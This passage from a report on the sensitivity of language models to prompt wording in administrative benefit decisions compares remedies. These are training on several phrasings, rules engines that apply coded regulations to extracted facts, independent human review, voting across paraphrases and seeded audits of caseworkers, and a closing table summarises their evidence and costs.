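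The simplest method, which used several phrasings in training but only one in each batch of examples, worked about as well as any other. Compared with ordinary training on a single phrasing, it raised the score under the worst phrasing from 0.210 to 0.363 on the smallest Llama model and from 0.308 to 0.449 on the smallest Qwen model. On the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, several of the methods significantly lowered the score under the worst phrasing. With every method, the gap between the best and worst phrasing remained as large as 40% to 57% of performance.

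PPCL and CoIN are more elaborate methods, but they mostly did no better. PPCL penalises a model during training when its output probabilities differ between phrasings. On the Llama models it reduced those differences for familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. CoIN trains a model to have similar hidden states for prompts with the same meaning and different hidden states for prompts that merely look alike. This worked very well when the prompt was followed by its correct answer, but the advantage almost disappeared at the end of the prompt alone. An office's model is never given the correct answer, so the office can't use most of this improvement.

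Seleznyov and colleagues found that training on varied formats produced the highest accuracy in their comparison but narrowed the gap between formats on only one of eight models.

Sadrieh's thesis directly addresses the conflict between phrasings. Suppose three phrasings of the same task would change one of the model's adjustable values by +3, +2 and −4. Ordinary training averages these changes to about +0.3, so the model learns almost nothing. Prompt-TIES first drops very small changes, then finds the prevailing direction and averages only the changes in that direction, here +3 and +2, to get +2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

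These methods nearly halved the variability within examples in fully retrained models. They reduced accuracy only slightly, although simply mixing phrasings produced the most accurate models. In the study with Štefánik, the 8-billion-parameter models were trained with a method that takes less computation and adjusts only a small set of added values, so it is uncertain whether models of the size an office would want would benefit. None of these experiments used administrative decisions, and retraining creates a new model that the office must audit from the beginning.

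### Letting a rules engine decide

The most thorough remedy is to stop asking the model for a decision. For a regulation that forbids backdating after 90 days, the work could be divided like this:

1. The model reads Ms Lind's letter and file, and enters 3 March as the date she lost her job, 9 June as the date of her application and 11 as the number of days in hospital. It marks the sentence from which it took each fact.
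2. Ms Lind reads the entries in plain language and corrects any mistakes.
3. The rules engine counts 98 days, applies the 90-day limit and refuses.

The engine never receives the letter, so a moving story and a terse note lead to the same result if they produce the same entries.

Someone first has to turn the regulation into code, an approach known as rules as code. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes Catala, a programming language for tax and benefits law, whose proponents want a lawyer and a programmer to write the code together. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* (2022) points out that the code becomes the policy most people experience. A misread exception would therefore affect everyone it covers.

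Language models can help with this translation, within limits. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, by Kennan and Garcia Guevara, reports four experiments by Georgetown University on public benefits policies from seven US states. The work began during a 2024 challenge with twelve teams from the United States and Canada. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, models could help generate code, but policies with complex logic still required outside knowledge and human oversight. The experiments ended in February 2025, so current models may do better.

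Even a modest success rate is more useful when a model writes code than when it decides individual cases, because lawyers can find faults in the code by running it on cases with known answers, then correct them once for everybody. The prompt's wording may affect the draft code, but it can't affect Ms Lind's file after the office has approved the code. However, the Georgetown experiments don't show how accurately a model extracts facts from applicants' letters, which has to be done for every file.

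Wording can still affect the decision when the model extracts facts from a letter. If the form has no field for illness at home, Ms Lind's sentence about being too weak to read her post is lost. If it has a general field for "reasons for the delay", the model may pick up the illness from a vivid letter but miss it in a clumsy one. The Danish asylum study suggests how hard extraction is, since even good models with good prompts mislabelled some of the Board's written decisions.

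Asking the applicant to confirm the details should catch a wrong date. It is less likely to catch an omission, because Ms Lind may not know that her condition after leaving hospital matters. The office's phrasing can also influence her. "You were out of hospital for 87 days. Is this correct?" encourages her to say yes and leaves out the explanation. Simplifying the questions may also reduce accuracy. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) raises this concern when discussing Escher and Banovic's audit of online benefits calculators, which replace long official forms with shorter, more convenient ones.

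Open terms are harder to handle, because no calculation settles whether Ms Lind had "good cause" or took "reasonable" steps to apply. The office could have the model fill in a yes-or-no field called "good cause", but the engine would then only repeat the model's judgement, and every wording effect would remain in what looked like a decision by fixed rules. Alternatively, a ministry could define the term, for example by requiring 14 days in hospital. The answers would then be consistent, but Ms Lind would lose however ill she was at home. Otherwise the engine has to stop at that condition and pass the file to a caseworker.

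### What human review can catch

Adding a human reviewer protects applicants only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the model for good reasons. The humanities grants are an extreme example of review failing, because the officials wanted to cancel nearly everything. But the experiment with St. Louis household profiles suggests that a prediction can also sway undecided people.

Reading the model's reasons carefully isn't enough either, since the tests on split appeals showed that a model can argue competently for both sides.

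People seem to contribute something useful when they judge a case independently. In the study by Subasic and colleagues, the annotators agreed far more across rewordings than the models did. However, they were experienced freelancers who hadn't seen a model's answer, not caseworkers with a recommendation on the screen and other files waiting. The order of work may therefore matter as much as whether a person is involved. If a caseworker records her own decision before seeing the model's, the office gets an independent second opinion but saves little labour.

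To limit the cost, the office could use disagreement among paraphrases to choose which files need an independent decision. Suppose it sends every file with a three-to-two vote to a caseworker. If each of five wordings independently gives the usual answer 80% of the time, about 26% of such files would go to a caseworker, and the majority answer would be the usual one in 99% of the rest. For clear files, where each wording gives the usual answer 99% of the time, only about one in 1,000 would need review. Voting may be more useful for flagging files than for deciding them. It can't detect a mistake that all five wordings share, so the office should also send caseworkers a random sample of the unanimous files.

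The office can test its reviewers as well as its model. It could add 50 closed files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the normal workload, while ensuring that no real decision is issued from them. If caseworkers corrected only 15 of the 50, the office would know that review was missing most errors.

### The methods compared

An office can combine these methods. For example, it can run every case through the same five prompt wordings and send a case to a caseworker when the answers differ. The table lists what each method can do alone.

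| Method | Variation it addresses | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing and logging | Repeat runs, caseworkers' phrasing, model changes | Strong for identical output from identical prompts | Keeps one arbitrary wording; needs control of the model; does nothing about applicants' wording |
| Voting across wordings | Format and paraphrase of the office's question | Seleznyov and colleagues: smaller gap between formats in 19 of 20 cases; mixed results for paraphrases | Up to five times the computing; shared errors survive |
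| Batch calibration | A prompt's general lean towards one answer | Smaller gap on six of eight small models | Needs probabilities; fails on unbalanced caseloads; can make one applicant's result depend on others |
| Added instructions | Framing | Hwang and colleagues: flips rose to about 50% with one instruction and fell with another | Almost free, but unpredictable |
| VALIGN | Framing, including in the case description | Overall flip rates fell by 3.7 to 15.4 points on three small models | Needs an open model; accuracy fell by up to 18.8 points on some tasks |
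| Training on several phrasings | Format and paraphrase | Sadrieh and Štefánik: better worst case on the smallest models, but a large gap remains | Training and a new audit; uncertain benefit for larger models |
| Rules engine after fact extraction | All wording effects after the facts are confirmed | Certain for fixed conditions; Kennan and Garcia Guevara support using models to draft code, with oversight | Coding and maintenance; extraction errors; can't settle open terms |
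| Independent human decision | Errors of any kind that the person doesn't share | Annotators agreed more than models across rewordings; the grants case shows how review can fail | Staff time; little protection if the reviewer sees the model's answer first |
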